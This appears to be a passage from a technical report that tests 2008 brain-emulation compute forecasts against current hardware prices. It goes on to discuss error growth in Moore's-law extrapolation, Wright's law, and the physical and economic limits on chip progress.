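|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 commodity formula | – | 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | $670 million |
| 2008 supercomputer formula | – | 5.0 × 10<sup>11</sup> | $2 million |
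| GB300 | 64-bit | 3.1 × 10<sup>7</sup> | $32 billion |
| H100 | 64-bit | 1.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> | $770 million |
| El Capitan | 64-bit | 3.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> | $330 million |
| GB300 | 32-bit | 1.9 × 10<sup>9</sup> | $530 million |
| H100 | 32-bit | 2.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | $390 million |
| Radeon RX 7900 XTX | 32-bit | 6.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> | $15 million |
| Average AI chip, late 2025 | 16-bit | 8.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | $11 million |

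El Capitan's figure is a measured Linpack score for a complete machine. The other hardware figures are theoretical peaks for chips or cards without the computers around them, so they make the hardware look somewhat better than it would in a complete machine.

The supercomputer formula was far too optimistic. It overestimates El Capitan's price-performance by a factor of about 170, and even the average AI chip at 16 bits falls short of the forecast by a factor of almost six. The average chip would come near the forecast only if it could run at 4 bits, because the same 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations would then amount to 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations.

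The formula went wrong in two ways. After 2008, the speed of the fastest machines grew tenfold about every 5.4 years, instead of every 3.7 as before. Part of that growth also came from bigger budgets. El Capitan is about 1,760 times as fast as Roadrunner, the machine that set the formula's starting level, but it cost six times as much. A dollar therefore buys about 290 times as much speed, or 440 times after inflation, so speed per dollar grew tenfold about every seven years.

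Sandberg and Bostrom's third formula forecasts the speed of the 500th machine on the Top500 list. They thought a brain emulation project could probably get such a machine for around $10 million. The formula starts from 9.0 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s in 2008 and grows tenfold every 3.92 years. (The printed version has the units wrong by a factor of a million.) For the start of 2026 it gives 3.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The 500th machine on the November 2026 list ran at 2.857 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (翁, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 2026), less than a hundredth of the forecast.

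That comparison is a little unfair to the formula, because the Top500 list no longer represents new hardware well. Only 27 of its 500 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and its organisers see growth moving to AI data centres. A trend fitted to the Top500 today would reflect this shift as well as progress in computing.

The commodity formula did much better. Its estimates are within about a factor of two for El Capitan, the H100 at both precisions, and the GB300 at 32 bits. It badly overestimates the GB300 at 64 bits because Nvidia left out most of the 64-bit circuitry, which AI customers rarely need. Nvidia can reverse such decisions, and its preliminary specifications for its next GPU list 33 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with 1.3 trillion for the GB300.

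The formula succeeded partly by luck, because it described ordinary computers built around general-purpose processors, while the hardware that matches it uses graphics chips. Compared with the commodity computers of 2007, the consumer graphics card's price-performance implies a tenfold gain every 3.5 years. But if the contested 2008 price of $0.20 for a billion FLOP/s on graphics chips was right, graphics hardware improved tenfold only about every 12 years. In that case, most of the apparent growth came from moving the work to a type of chip that was already cheap, and a project that has already made the move cannot gain from it again.

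Memory complicates the forecast further. Epoch AI's 2023 analysis found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips doubled only about every four years, which means a tenfold increase takes 13 to 14 years. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists El Capitan at 1.74 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s on a benchmark that depends heavily on moving data, about 1 percent of its Linpack score. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain needs around 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single GPU of the GB300's generation is fast enough for this but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the project would need four to seven GPUs for the memory alone.

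Including memory does not always make growth look slower. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while a measure of how much work AI agents can do on the same hardware, which takes memory and communication into account, grew 4.6-fold. Both figures include the purchase of more chips, so neither is a price-performance trend, but the difference between them comes from the choice of measure.

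### The precision that neural simulation needs

The 2008 commodity formula was either about right or far too pessimistic, depending largely on whether an emulation can use faster, low-precision arithmetic. Ferreira reports in *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* that El Capitan reached 1.67 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second on a mixed-precision test. That was nearly ten times its 64-bit score at the time.

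For models of neurons firing, 32 bits appear to be enough. Stimberg, Goodman and Nowotny (2020), in *Brian2GeNN*, ran a network of 16,000 fairly detailed neurons for ten simulated seconds on ordinary processors and on GPUs. At 64 bits, the two kinds of hardware produced identical spikes. At 32 bits, rounding differences shifted some spikes, but every neuron fired the same number of times, and only nine had a spike that moved by more than one 0.1-millisecond time step. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) also found 32 bits enough for a model of a small circuit in the cortex, and suggested that 16 might be enough.

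Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Spark*, tested 16-bit arithmetic. They simulated three standard models of a single neuron, from a very simple one to the detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, and compared the spikes with those from established 32-bit software over 100 one-second runs. The spike trains agreed closely. When one simulation produced an extra spike, the two usually realigned soon afterwards. Franco and Gershenson warn that some functions, such as exponentials, may become unstable at 16 bits, and that even the order of operations may matter.

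Those tests ran for seconds, but an emulation would also have to learn over days and years. *Towards simulations of long-term behavior of neural networks*, which simulated hours of changing connections between brain regions, rejected 32-bit numbers because rounding would lose some of the changes in connection strength. In the standard 16-bit format, for example, the next number after 1 is about 1.001. If a connection has a strength of 1 and each experience should add 0.0004, the computer rounds every sum back to 1 and the connection never changes. At 32 bits the steps are about 8,000 times finer, but a simulation can still lose very small, frequent changes. Programmers can store the connection strengths at high precision and do the rest of the work at low precision, as Franco and Gershenson also suggest, but this gives up some of the memory savings.

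The matrix units, which provide most of an AI chip's speed at 16 bits, are a separate obstacle because they are fast only for large matrix multiplications. Spikes travel along irregular connections, which are hard to arrange in that form. In one of Stimberg and colleagues' simulations on a GPU, passing spikes between neurons took 82 percent of the computing time. An emulation that handles spikes this way would get much less than the average AI chip's nominal 9 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per dollar.

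The 32-bit prices are therefore the most defensible basis for a forecast at present, but they still leave a wide range. At the decade time of 8.2 years for all GPUs, a project with $1 million in 2025 dollars could afford 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s in about 2036 if consumer cards were adequate, and in about 2047 if it needed H100s. Consumer cards have much slower connections between chips, which makes the earlier date less likely. The Roadmap's commodity date of 2042 falls between the two estimates, while its corrected supercomputer date of 2026 is at least a decade too early by either estimate.

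## How forecast error grows with the number of years ahead

A forecaster who has chosen a trend still has to estimate how far off the extrapolation is likely to be. Prices fall faster than average in some years, when a new manufacturing process arrives, and more slowly in others, when there is a shortage. The error after several decades depends on whether these deviations fade or last.

### Deviations that fade and deviations that last

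The usual way to fit Moore's law is to plot the logarithm of price against time and draw the straight line closest to the points. This treats each year's price as the value on the line plus a random deviation that doesn't affect the next year's price. If chips cost 25 percent more than the line implies this year, the forecast for next year is still on the line. A forecast for 2060 is then as certain as one for 2030, apart from any error in the line itself.

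Some deviations from the trend are temporary. SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, reports that a shortage of memory chips pushed prices per transistor above their long-run trend between 2016 and 2018, and argues that such gaps always close once supply catches up with demand. But if a manufacturing process arrives two years late, the processes that build on it will probably be late too, and prices may never return to their earlier trend.

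Farmer and Lafond use a model in which every deviation lasts, the random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of price changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

y<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t−1</sub> + μ + n<sub>t</sub>

Here y is the natural logarithm of price, μ is the drift and n is the shock. Next year's change starts from the current price, which has no tendency to return to its earlier trend.

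Good and bad shocks partly cancel. When shocks are independent, their variances (the averages of their squares) add up, so the total after τ years has τ times the variance of one year's shock and is typically √τ times as large. After 25 years, the price will typically be five times as far from the forecast as after one year, even if the forecaster knew the average rate exactly.

Most price records contain only 15 or 20 yearly figures, too few for the standard statistical tests to tell the two models apart. The main argument for the random walk is that it forecasts better on average, especially over short periods. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted straight lines to a very similar set of prices, and its short-term forecasts were less accurate. One likely reason is that a random walk forecast starts from the latest price, while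 a fitted line may already be some distance from it.

### Deriving the error formula

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the average rate from past data. With m past yearly changes, the estimate μ̂ is simply their average. The forecast for a horizon of τ years is the latest log price plus μ̂τ. The actual log price will be the latest one plus μτ plus τ new shocks. Subtracting the forecast from the actual value gives

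error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> + … + n<sub>τ</sub>)

Let K be the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of one year's shock. The variance of the error then has two sources:

- The τ future shocks each have variance K², so together they contribute τK².
- The average of m past changes has variance K²/m. The forecast repeats any error in this rate every year, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². This contributes τ²K²/m.

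The error in the rate comes from past shocks, which are independent of future ones, so the two contributions add:

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks and error in the estimated rate contribute equally to the squared error when the horizon τ is as long as the record. The typical error grows roughly with the square root of τ at much shorter horizons, where future shocks dominate, and in proportion to τ at much longer ones, where error in the rate dominates. With 37 yearly changes, error in the rate accounts for about a fifth of the squared error at 10 years and more than half at 50. A longer record reduces the error in the rate but not the error from future shocks.

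The forecaster also has to estimate K, and doing so multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor doubles the expected squared error when m is 5, but adds only 6 percent when m is 37.

The estimated rate is an average of yearly changes, and it depends only on the first and last prices in the record because all the prices in between cancel when the changes are added up. A record that begins or ends in an unusual year therefore gives a misleading rate, however many years it covers.

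### Shocks that carry over into the next year

Farmer and Lafond found that the squared errors in real forecasts were about twice as large as this formula predicts. In most of their price records, a year of unusually slow progress tended to be followed by another slow one. Part of this pattern may come from averaging prices over calendar years, which can spread one event across two yearly figures.

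To allow for this, they let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. The value that best matched their results was θ = 0.63. A shock that adds 10 percent to the price this year then adds roughly another 6 percent next year. The formula becomes

expected squared error = K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

With θ = 0, this reduces to the simpler formula. For long horizons and long records, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, approximate the full formula by multiplying the simpler one by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). For θ = 0.63 that factor is 1.9, so the typical error is about 1.4 times as large.

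Farmer and Lafond chose the value 0.63 to make the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they measured the carry-over directly in each price record and averaged the results, they got only about 0.25. The higher value may be making up for other faults in the model, such as rates that change over time. It gives more realistic error ranges, but it is weak evidence about how long shocks persist.

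The next table shows how each step increases the error for transistor prices, given a volatility of 0.24 and 37 past changes. An entry of 3 means that the forecast will typically be off by a factor of about three in either direction. For the first row, the yearly deviations from the line are assumed to have the same standard deviation, 0.24.

| Assumption | 1 year | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
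|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations fade, rate known | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Deviations add up, rate known | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Deviations add up, rate estimated | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 13 |
| The same, with carry-over of 0.63 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 35 |

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date and checked against what happened. They collected price or cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. These included transistors, solar panels, polystyrene, beer and milk.

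For every possible starting year, they estimated the rate from the five most recent yearly changes and extrapolated it. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. Five changes are far too few for a good forecast, but the aim was to test whether the formula could predict the size of the errors, and short windows allowed many forecasts from short records.

Some technologies have much more erratic prices than others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's volatility and by the error growth that the formula predicts for that forecast's horizon. If the formula is right, the rescaled errors should all follow a single known distribution, a bell curve with thick tails. Many of the forecasts overlapped in time, so their errors were not independent. To account for this, they used the model to generate thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure as the real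 one and checked whether the real errors looked like the artificial ones.

With θ = 0.63, the errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, though at one and two years they were near the upper edge of the expected range. In 16 to 21 percent of the artificial datasets, the errors differed from the predicted distribution at least as much as the real errors did. With θ = 0.25, that happened in about 1 percent of them or fewer. The errors also shrank when the forecasts used longer windows, up to 16 changes, as they should if each technology improves at a steady underlying rate.

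The formula was less accurate about the direction of the errors. It assumes that progress is as likely to be faster than forecast as slower, and the errors showed no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond caution that few technologies have records long enough to test this.

Only nine of the 53 technologies have the 26 years of prices needed to test a 20-year forecast. Two of the nine, transistors and DRAM (the main type of computer memory), are computer hardware. American milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of the forecasts. Milk's large share probably did not distort the main result, which hardly changed when every technology counted equally or when a random half of them was left out. Farmer and Lafond also report that extending the horizon to 73 years made no significant difference. But milk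 is the only technology with forecasts beyond 34 years, and its cost fell by just 2 percent a year.

### Transistors and memory chips

The transistor record has 38 yearly prices, and so 37 yearly changes. The natural log of the price fell by an average of 0.50 a year, which is a price drop of 39 percent a year, or tenfold every 4.6 years.

For a ten-year forecast, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7. The correction for carry-over raises this to 22.9. Multiplying the square root of 22.9, which is 4.79, by the volatility of 0.24 gives a standard deviation of 1.15 in the log price. Since e<sup>1.15</sup> is about 3.2, the price has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between a third and three times the forecast.

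Dividing this error by the yearly rate of decline in log price gives the error in the date. If the log price is 1.15 above the forecast, it takes another 1.15/0.50, or 2.3, years of average progress to fall to the forecast level. The table gives the results for transistors and for DRAM, whose log price fell by 0.45 a year with a volatility of 0.38.

| Horizon | Transistor price error | Transistor date error | DRAM price error | DRAM date error |
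|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | factor of 3.2 | 2.3 years | factor of 6.2 | 4.1 years |
| 25 years | factor of 8.3 | 4.2 years | factor of 29 | 7.5 years |
| 50 years | factor of 35 | 7.1 years | factor of 290 | 12.6 years |

The price errors look large and the date errors fairly small because the price trend is steep. Transistor prices would fall by almost 11 orders of magnitude in 50 years, and a factor of 35 is only 1.5 orders of magnitude. These errors are one standard deviation. A 95 percent range is about twice as wide in years, and for transistors at 50 years it includes prices up to about 1,200 times higher or lower than forecast.

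The range of possible arrival dates extends further after the forecast date than before it, although dividing by the rate gives the same error in both directions. If progress has been slow because the true rate is lower than the estimate, the remaining gap will also close slowly. For a transistor price that the trend reaches in 50 years, the edges of the range reach it 6.4 years early and 8.0 years late. For DRAM, they reach it 10.5 years early and 15.8 years late.

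Transistors and DRAM improved at nearly the same rate, so most of the difference comes from volatility. DRAM is the more typical case. Across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that those that improved faster had more volatile prices, with volatility roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. This formula gives 0.40 for transistors, well above the actual 0.24, and 0.36 for DRAM, close to the actual 0.38. A forecaster with no reason to expect prices as steady as those of transistors should use errors closer to those for DRAM.

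The same relation gives a rough error range for 2059, when the 2006 to 2021 trend for all graphics chips would close a gap of four orders of magnitude. That trend's yearly rate of 0.28 suggests a volatility of about 0.23. With only 15 years of data, the one-standard-deviation range runs from about 2050 to 2075. This range covers only the error in extrapolating and assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right measure and target.

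### Transistor prices in recent years

At the historical rate, the price of a transistor should fall about 150-fold in ten years, with a one-standard-deviation range of 47-fold to 470-fold. Recent evidence on prices and costs is patchy and gives three very different answers.

According to SemiWiki, revenue per transistor, averaged over all kinds of chip, was falling by about 32 percent a year in 2019. At that pace it would fall 47-fold in ten years, which is just at the slow edge of the range.

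The price per transistor has fallen less for retail processors. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* notes that current processors have well over ten times as many transistors as those from a decade earlier and cost slightly less. If the true figure is not far above tenfold, the price per transistor fell about two standard deviations more slowly than the trend.

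The claim that PC Gamer was disputing is about manufacturing. According to Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, Google's Milind Shah told a 2023 engineering conference that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation and had stayed flat since. Or-Bach had predicted the same thing in 2014. Under the formula, a decade without any fall has almost no chance of happening, because it would be more than four standard deviations from the forecast. If Shah is right, then the process it describes has changed.

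These figures can all be true because they describe different things. The industry makes far more transistors for memory, especially flash storage, than for processors, so the average transistor price can keep falling quickly while processors improve more slowly. A shop price also includes design costs and profit, which can shrink even when manufacturing costs don't. All three figures fall short of the old rate, and the two for processors, which do an emulation's arithmetic, fall short by the most.

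### Wright's law

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, is the main alternative to extrapolating over time. Under this law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Because progress then depends on production experience rather than time, the law might seem to offer a separate check on a Moore's law forecast.

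Wright's law provides only a limited check on Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts with both laws on 51 technologies, nearly all of those in the earlier study. In the great majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law did slightly better overall, but Lafond and colleagues gave it the actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have. Nagy and colleagues compared six such laws on 62 technologies and also found Wright's law the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind.

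The reason is that cumulative production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose the log of cost falls by ω for each unit of growth in the log of cumulative production, which itself grows by r each year. The log of cost then falls by ω × r each year, so cost follows an exponential trend. For transistors, ω was 0.849 and r was 0.582, which gives 0.494, almost the same as the 0.498 that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. Each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 44 percent, and cumulative production doubled about every 14 months.

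Production fluctuates from year to year, but cumulative production smooths out many of the fluctuations. It therefore adds little information beyond the date, and agreement between the two laws gives a forecaster little extra reason for confidence.

The two laws give different forecasts if the growth of production changes. Fifty more years at the old rate would multiply the total number of transistors ever made by about four trillion. If the growth rate r fell by half, Wright's law would predict price falls of only 22 percent a year, and a tenfold fall in price would take 9.3 years instead of 4.7. SemiWiki predicts a slowdown of this kind, which a Moore's law forecast does not include, as the total takes longer and longer to double, even if each doubling still brings the same percentage saving.

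To forecast a date with Wright's law, however, a forecaster must first forecast production. It is also uncertain how much of the fall in cost comes from experience, since cheaper chips sell in larger numbers. The forecast also depends on what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of the equipment that makes hydrogen from water, found that different reasonable versions of the model gave materially different cost projections with the same learning rate. The versions differ, for example, in how much experience with one variant of a technology lowers the cost of another. A forecaster of chip costs likewise has to decide whether making more flash memory helps to make processors cheaper.

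### Newer tests

Although progress tends to fall short of long-range forecasts, it sometimes exceeds them. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from various past years with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Models based on Moore's and Wright's laws came closer than experts did, and their ranges included the actual cost more often. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology.

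Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change in the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. They studied only one period and a group of related technologies, so CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that more research is needed. If Meng and colleagues are right about the cause, a whole sector can depart from its past trend at once, and errors for related technologies will not average out. An emulation forecast depends on processors, memory and networking equipment, which come from the same industry and could miss their trends together.

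Direct tests on computer chips have covered shorter periods. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes one in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the counts up to 2018, four years ahead. An emulation forecast may need to look ten times as far ahead. In another test from the review, researchers used aircraft data from 1970 to 2000 to predict performance in 2016, and an ecological model of competing species was more accurate than Moore's law.

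Other researchers have looked for ways to forecast technologies that have no price record, which would be useful if emulation needs a new kind of hardware. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customization they needed, then assigned each component a learning rate typical of similar technologies. In a check against solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs. Solar and wind power already had long histories, though, so this test was easier than forecasting a machine that nobody has built.

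### Why the errors for an emulation are probably larger

The calculated errors for 25 and 50 years are best read as lower bounds. The main hindcasts stop at 20 years, and the formula assumes that the drift and the volatility never change. A 50-year forecast from 37 yearly changes therefore assumes that the next 50 years will behave like a shorter past period. Farmer and Lafond note that computing improved at an accelerating rate over very long spans, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less. Past prices also don't reflect physical and economic limits that chip makers have not yet reached.

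The choice of technologies also made the test easier. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not improved significantly, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. They judged improvement over each technology's whole record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster in 2026 cannot know whether computing will still be improving steadily in 2076.

On the other hand, Farmer and Lafond expect that cleaner data would reduce the errors, because some of the records mix prices with costs or ignore changes in quality, as with television sets. The formula may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic at the horizons the data cover, but this doesn't show whether it is too pessimistic at longer ones.

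The underlying rate may also change, as it seems to have done in Sandberg and Bostrom's price data. The three 20-year periods imply yearly rates of 0.52, 0.26 and 0.66, which have a standard deviation of 0.20. Random shocks alone would cause some variation, but with the volatility of transistor prices and a carry-over of 0.63, 20-year averages should typically lie within about 0.07 of the long-run rate. The yearly shocks would have to be nearly three times as large as those in transistor prices to explain the difference. Three periods are too few to show whether computer prices had shocks that large or the underlying rate changed. If the shocks were that large, the typical error in the predicted date for a forecast 50 years ahead would be about 19 years instead of 7.

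## Physical and economic limits that past data cannot show

The error formula assumes that the average rate of improvement stays the same. A structural break, which is a lasting change in the rate or form of a trend, violates this assumption. Errors from ordinary shocks build up slowly because good and bad years partly cancel, but after a break every later year adds error in the same direction.

A 50-year forecast of transistor prices at the historical rate assumes that the log price falls by 0.50 a year, or 25 in total. If the rate halves after ten years, a fall of 20 remains, which takes another 80 years at 0.25 a year. The price then reaches its target 40 years late, whereas the formula's typical error at that horizon was seven years. A forecaster could not have predicted the change from the earlier prices, because they look the same whether or not the rate is about to change. To anticipate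 a break, a forecaster has to study what causes the trend and whether those causes can continue.

### The break of the mid-2000s

Computing has already had one such break, when Dennard scaling ended. Dennard scaling required engineers to lower the voltage each time they shrank transistors. Transistors that run on a lower voltage must switch on more easily, which makes them leak more current when they are off. Figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) show that leakage power rose from about 0.01 percent of switching power in chips with one-micrometre features to about 10 percent at 100 nanometres.

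Once the voltage stops falling, shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4, instead of the 2.7 calculated earlier. If the transistors also switch 1.4 times as fast, a square millimetre of chip gives off twice as much heat as before. Even if they run no faster, it gives off about 40 percent more.

Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*. Single-threaded performance, the speed at which a processor runs one sequence of instructions, grew 50 percent a year around 2000 and has grown about 5 percent a year since, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*. A tenfold gain would take under 6 years at the earlier rate and 47 years at the later one.

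Other measures changed much less. Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Speed per dollar kept growing because designers used the extra transistors for more processor cores, and because large computing jobs moved to GPUs and other specialised chips. The 2008 commodity formula still came within a factor of two of the H100, although most of its data predated the break. Emulation can use parallel chips, so the break matters little for it. But Constantin estimates that further specialisation could make chips at most another ten times faster.

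### Transistor size

The nearest physical limit is the size of the transistor. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when this limit will stop the growth in GPU speed, using data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. The number of cores and the process size together explain 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of 32-bit speed. Process size is the length in nanometres used to name each manufacturing generation.

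Epoch AI extended the trends in GPU process size and number of cores until each reached a limit, and ran this model 1,000 times with randomly drawn limits. In most runs, process size stopped shrinking between 0.7 and 3 nanometres (a silicon atom is about 0.4 nanometres across). Designers could then still add cores by giving each one fewer transistors, until the cores were about as simple as the simplest in the data. The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Speed levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per GPU.

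Current chips are just below that range. The H100 performs 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> 32-bit operations a second, and the prices in the earlier comparison imply about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> for the GB300. This gain of 20 percent in about three years is weak evidence that a physical limit is starting to slow growth, because Nvidia has been putting its transistors into low-precision matrix units, which the model leaves out.

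Epoch AI also converts the plateau into a price, 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> operations per dollar over three years of use. This appears to be mistakenly given per dollar instead of per GPU, because a GPU running at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for three years performs about 10<sup>22</sup> operations. If a GPU costs $1,000, the plateau is 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s per dollar. At that level, the 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s for a spiking neural network would cost $1 million to $10 million, and the 10<sup>22</sup> for an electrophysiological model would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

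The model's main weakness is that process size is a label rather than a measurement. As *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains, nothing on a "2-nanometre" chip measures 2 nanometres, and neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart. The same roadmap includes a generation labelled 0.2 nanometres, below the model's hard limit of 0.7 nanometres. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and replies that the label has closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors. That was true of the chips in its data, but a future chip can be labelled below 0.7 nanometres without any part of its transistors being that small.

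The model also doesn't account for stacking transistors in layers. Epoch AI cites a higher limit from Cotra, who in 2020 expected the price of computing to fall by about six orders of magnitude before levelling off. Her estimate includes specialised chips and cheaper production as well as smaller transistors. Even after subtracting the progress since 2020, it leaves room for at least four orders of magnitude more improvement than the model's plateau does. At the rate for all GPUs, a tenfold improvement every 8.2 years, that additional progress would take more than 30 years.

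### Energy per operation

Almost all processors use a technology called CMOS, which builds circuits from pairs of complementary transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated how many operations per joule it could ever perform. They divided the energy of one operation into two parts:

- switching transistors, which costs the energy per switch times the number of switches;
- charging wires, which costs the capacitance per unit length, times the length of each wire, times the number of wires, times the voltage squared.

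They put the energy of a switch at 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules, and the number of switches in a 4-bit operation at 30 to 3,000. The figure of 30 comes from a very simple multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The figure of 3,000 allows for control circuits and other overheads.

Ho and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from all the ranges many times. Their central estimate was about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule at 4 bits. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, so there is an even chance that progress will stop before efficiency has improved about 200-fold. One standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

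If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, a 200-fold improvement takes about 21 years. Starting from the H100, released in 2022, chips would reach the limit around 2043, with a range of 2037 to 2049. The rate appears to have held up so far. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a review of its writer's own forecasts from late 2021, reports an AI model's estimate that efficiency at 16 and 8 bits has since grown about 2.9-fold, or one doubling every 2.6 years.

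Reaching the limit would not immediately stop computing from getting cheaper, because energy is still a small part of the cost. But if hardware prices kept falling while energy efficiency stayed the same, electricity would make up a growing share of the cost.

### Landauer's limit and the ultimate bounds

Thermodynamics sets a lower limit on the energy needed to erase information. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is the Boltzmann constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and heat has to carry away the lost disorder. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, which leaves out the factor of ln 2, but the difference is negligible next to their ranges.) Practical transistors need perhaps 10 to 100 times more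 energy to keep random heat from flipping the stored bits.

The table shows the power that three of the levels of detail from 2008 would need at each efficiency. The last row assumes that an operation erases only one bit, far fewer than any existing arithmetic circuit erases.

| Efficiency | Spiking network, 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s | Electrophysiology, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s | Single molecules, 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s |
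|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 16 bits | 0.7 megawatts | 7 gigawatts | 7 × 10<sup>30</sup> watts |
| Estimated CMOS limit at 16 bits | 3.4 kilowatts | 34 megawatts | 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> watts |
| Landauer's limit | 0.003 watts | 29 watts | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> watts |

Energy limits would not prevent a spiking network emulation. An electrophysiological emulation would need the output of several large power stations on today's hardware, but only that of a small one on hardware at the CMOS limit. At 32 bits, both kinds of emulation would need about four times as much power at the CMOS limit.

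For an emulation that simulates single molecules, the trend continues past a physical limit. Even at Landauer's limit, the emulation would need nearly two billion times the world's energy use, which Ho and colleagues put at 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules a year, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. Sandberg and Bostrom's dates of 2111 and 2201 for this level are therefore impossible for any room-temperature computer that erases information as it works. Cooling the computer lowers the limit only in proportion to its temperature, and refrigeration takes energy too. Reversible computing avoids the limit by not erasing information, but Ho and colleagues leave it out because it would require a substantial redesign of the hardware.

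The highest bounds come from quantum mechanics, which limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one state to another. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as usable energy, Hans Bremermann's version allows about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second and Seth Lloyd's about 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. By Lloyd's bound, about 20 micrograms of matter could run the single-molecule emulation. Nobody knows how to build a machine like this, so these bounds don't help set a date.

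### When smaller transistors stop being cheaper

Manufacturers may stop shrinking transistors for economic reasons before they reach physical limits. Smaller transistors lower the cost of emulation only if each one costs less. Google's Shah claims that the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation. Industry estimates that Constantin cites support this claim and suggest that the cost has risen since.

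New generations are also arriving less often. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* reports a timeline from the Belgian research centre imec, with new generations in 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2025, and then one every three years until 2046. Each generation also brings a smaller increase in density. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* finds that the densest chips on sale in late 2025 had only about 35 percent more transistors per unit area than those of 2020. A doubling every 2.2 years would have made them almost five times as dense. The comparison slightly understates progress, since it was made just before the first 2-nanometre chips came out. But SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, did not shrink at all between the 5-nanometre generation and the main version of the 3-nanometre one, and the next generation improves its density by less than 20 percent.

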